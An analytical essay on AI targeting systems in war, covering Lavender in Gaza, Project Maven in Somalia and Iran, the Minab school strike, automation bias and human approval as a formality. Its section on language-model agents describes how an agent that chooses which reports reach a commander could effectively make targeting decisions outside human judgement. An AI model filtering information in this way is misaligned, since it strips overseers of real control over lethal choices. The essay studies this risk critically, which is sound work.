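The best-known reports of AI targeting systems concern Israel's war in Gaza after October 2023. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) uses them as a case study and discusses three systems: The Gospel, which reportedly proposes buildings to attack; Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants; and Where's Daddy?, which tracks when those people go home. Dorsey and Bo argue that such systems now help identify, select and nominate targets, and could displace people from legally significant decisions.

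Much of what the public knows about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Some of them said that early in the war they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

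*Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (Patrick Kingsley and colleagues, 2024) describes an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. It also reports that the military often used mobile phone activity across a whole neighbourhood to estimate how many civilians were present, instead of watching the particular building.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts examine each target independently and that officers assess the expected harm and military advantage of every strike. It acknowledged changing its rules after the October attack but said they remained lawful.

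If the officers' account is right, nobody weighed proportionality during those 20 seconds. Commanders had done something like it earlier, when they decided how many civilian deaths to accept for killing a junior militant. Such a limit resembles the "price tag" that Zając discusses for tanks. Lavender may have supplied names much faster than analysts could, but people chose the most alarming figures in these reports, the 15 or 20 civilian deaths.

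The public does not know how many strikes began with Lavender, how often officers rejected its suggestions, or how the harm estimates compared with the actual deaths. The officers spoke anonymously, and their experience may not have been typical.

### Project Maven from Somalia to Iran

The main American system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply AI to drone video and other intelligence. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) traces its early use in Syria and Somalia, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the compound that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected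 his claim and never released the results of a second review.

A person made the decision in this case, but public accounts do not show what the commander weighed. The commander may have made a quick judgement about a threat to the raiding party, or simply assumed that a vehicle on the screen was hostile.

Shabibi also finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm rose after its introduction. This counts against promises that AI would make strikes more accurate, but it is weak evidence that Maven caused the rise. The US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified.

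By 2026 the project had produced the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public description. The system combined 179 sources of data in 2024 and has added more since. Its image-recognition programs draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can pick one, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result. In exercises, a cell of about 20 people performed as well as one of more than 2,000 had during the invasion of Iraq.

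The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that senior officials said Maven identified priority targets and helped choose weapons in the campaign that began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 in 38 days. RTÉ reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on Maven's performance.

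CSIS states that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing the quality of judgement, because users can check the labels that the AI attaches to objects. Checking that an object is a missile launcher is useful, but it is a judgement about what the object is. None of these accounts describes a program that judges whether expected harm is excessive, or how officers made that judgement for 13,000 targets.

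### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 156 to more than 170, most of them children. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

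The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door. According to Just Security, the two were separate by 2016, and satellite images showed the change, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as military. Officers reportedly used the old listing without checking it.

This was a failure to verify the target, and it shows that a proportionality verdict is of little use when the facts are wrong. An officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility might have expected almost no civilian deaths. Just Security points out that such an assessment would satisfy the proportionality rule on its face, and that a lawyer relying on the same data would not have found the error. With that data, a thoughtful commander would have approved the strike, and so would an accurate machine.

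Reports disagree about AI's role in the error. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Other reports mention over-reliance on AI. Just Security raises the possibility that software passed on an old human mistake and made it look newly confirmed.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's targeting software contained alerts about outdated intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, the officials trusted the software too little, and heeding its alerts could have saved the school.

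### Automation bias and time pressure

The better-known danger is that people trust software too much, and some of the clearest measurements of this come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

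Relying on a machine may also weaken the skills people need to disagree with it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI in some colonoscopies. After they began, the share of their colonoscopies without AI in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

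These effects are large, even though the doctors were not working in combat. But researchers could measure them only because the correct reading of each scan was known. Nobody has published a comparable figure for officers judging proportionality, and it is hard to see how anyone could produce one for close cases.

Time pressure should make matters worse. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets, and he expects mistakes to follow. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

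The pace of the Iran campaign is some evidence that reviews were hasty, but it is not proof. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many teams work at once, and planners had presumably chosen many of the first day's targets long before. If each careful verdict took two hours, 84 teams could handle 1,000 in a day. A large military could staff that many teams, but it is not publicly known whether the US military did anything like this.

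Software could leave more time for judgement. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has said that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it, according to CSIS. At that rate, an analyst had three minutes in every 100 to think about a target. If software gathers the data, the army can give the analyst all 100 minutes for one target, or keep the three minutes and process 33 targets. Commanders who measure success by the number of targets struck will tend to choose the second option.

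### Agents that decide what the commander sees

AI agents built on language models could take over more than data gathering. Davidovic argues against using them in targeting because of four of their features.

- Initiative: the agent carries on without instructions and decides when to ask a person for help.
- Interpretation: it works out what an instruction or an ambiguous report means.
- Goal-directedness: it breaks a commander's aim into smaller goals and changes their order as events unfold.
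- Dynamic memory: it draws on earlier observations, so it may treat two situations differently although they look the same to the people watching.

Davidovic proposes, as a minimum test, that human judgement must be part of the explanation for an outcome. Suppose a police officer gives a prosecutor the evidence against a suspect but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's selection of evidence explains it. An agent that chooses which reports reach a commander is in the officer's position.

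One objection is that people already exercised judgement when they designed and tested the agent. Davidovic answers that an agent that keeps revising its goals produces results too far from what its designers intended. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic doubts that anyone could follow so many steps without a second AI to interpret them, and then the human would be judging the second AI's work.

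The prosecutor example is persuasive partly because the officer left out decisive evidence, the video, which an accurate agent would have passed along. Commanders have always depended on staff to select what information reaches them, but those staff were people who could be asked why they left something out.

The test gives a less sweeping result for the command post. Suppose an agent reports that the post is directing an attack and that the expected toll is 1.9 deaths, and the commander approves. The commander's weighing is part of the explanation, along with the agent's selection, if he or she would have refused had the post been less important, but not if he or she approves whatever the agent presents. Agents displace more human judgement when they also interpret what the enemy intends, because that interpretation largely settles what the target is worth. According to CSIS, a former Maven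 technology chief has said that language models can help analysts interpret enemy intent.

Palantir's documents describe AI assistants within Maven, but Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how widely militaries use agents to combine battlefield data.

### If approval is a formality

People draw opposite lessons from such evidence. Suppose an officer glances at each strike the software proposes and approves them all. Removing the officer would change neither the strikes nor the reasons anyone could give for them. The choice would then be between the machine's verdict and the same verdict with an officer's signature, which is a much smaller difference than the report's title suggests. Davidovic goes further, calling final approval in such cases "window-dressing" that distracts governments from safeguards that might work, such as better testing.

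Someone who values human judgement can accept all these facts and conclude that the army should restore it by giving officers more time, fewer targets and a reason to disagree. States have discussed the wording "context-appropriate" judgement and control in Geneva, but it would mean little if an officer could satisfy it with a glance.

One side compares the machine with what officers do now, and the other compares it with what officers could do. Facts about current practice cannot show which comparison matters, because that depends on why human judgement is valuable and what it would take to restore it. If thresholds and scores were displacing judgement long before AI, armies may have to develop careful weighing of each strike for the first time rather than restore it.

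Rejection rates alone cannot show how often approval is a formality, because an officer who approves 99% of proposals might be careless or might have an excellent staff. Airports have a better method, which is to insert false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners watch and record how many they catch. An army could similarly include 50 proposals for clearly disproportionate strikes in its planning exercises. Officers would be exercising judgement if they caught 45 of these, but their approval would be little more than a formality if they caught only five.

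Armies could also learn more from real strikes. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the decision afterwards, whether a human or a machine made it. Such checks would reveal misidentified targets and harm estimates that were consistently too low, but they would not show whether the proportionality verdicts were accurate, because there is no agreed standard of accuracy for either the deployed systems or the officers who use them.
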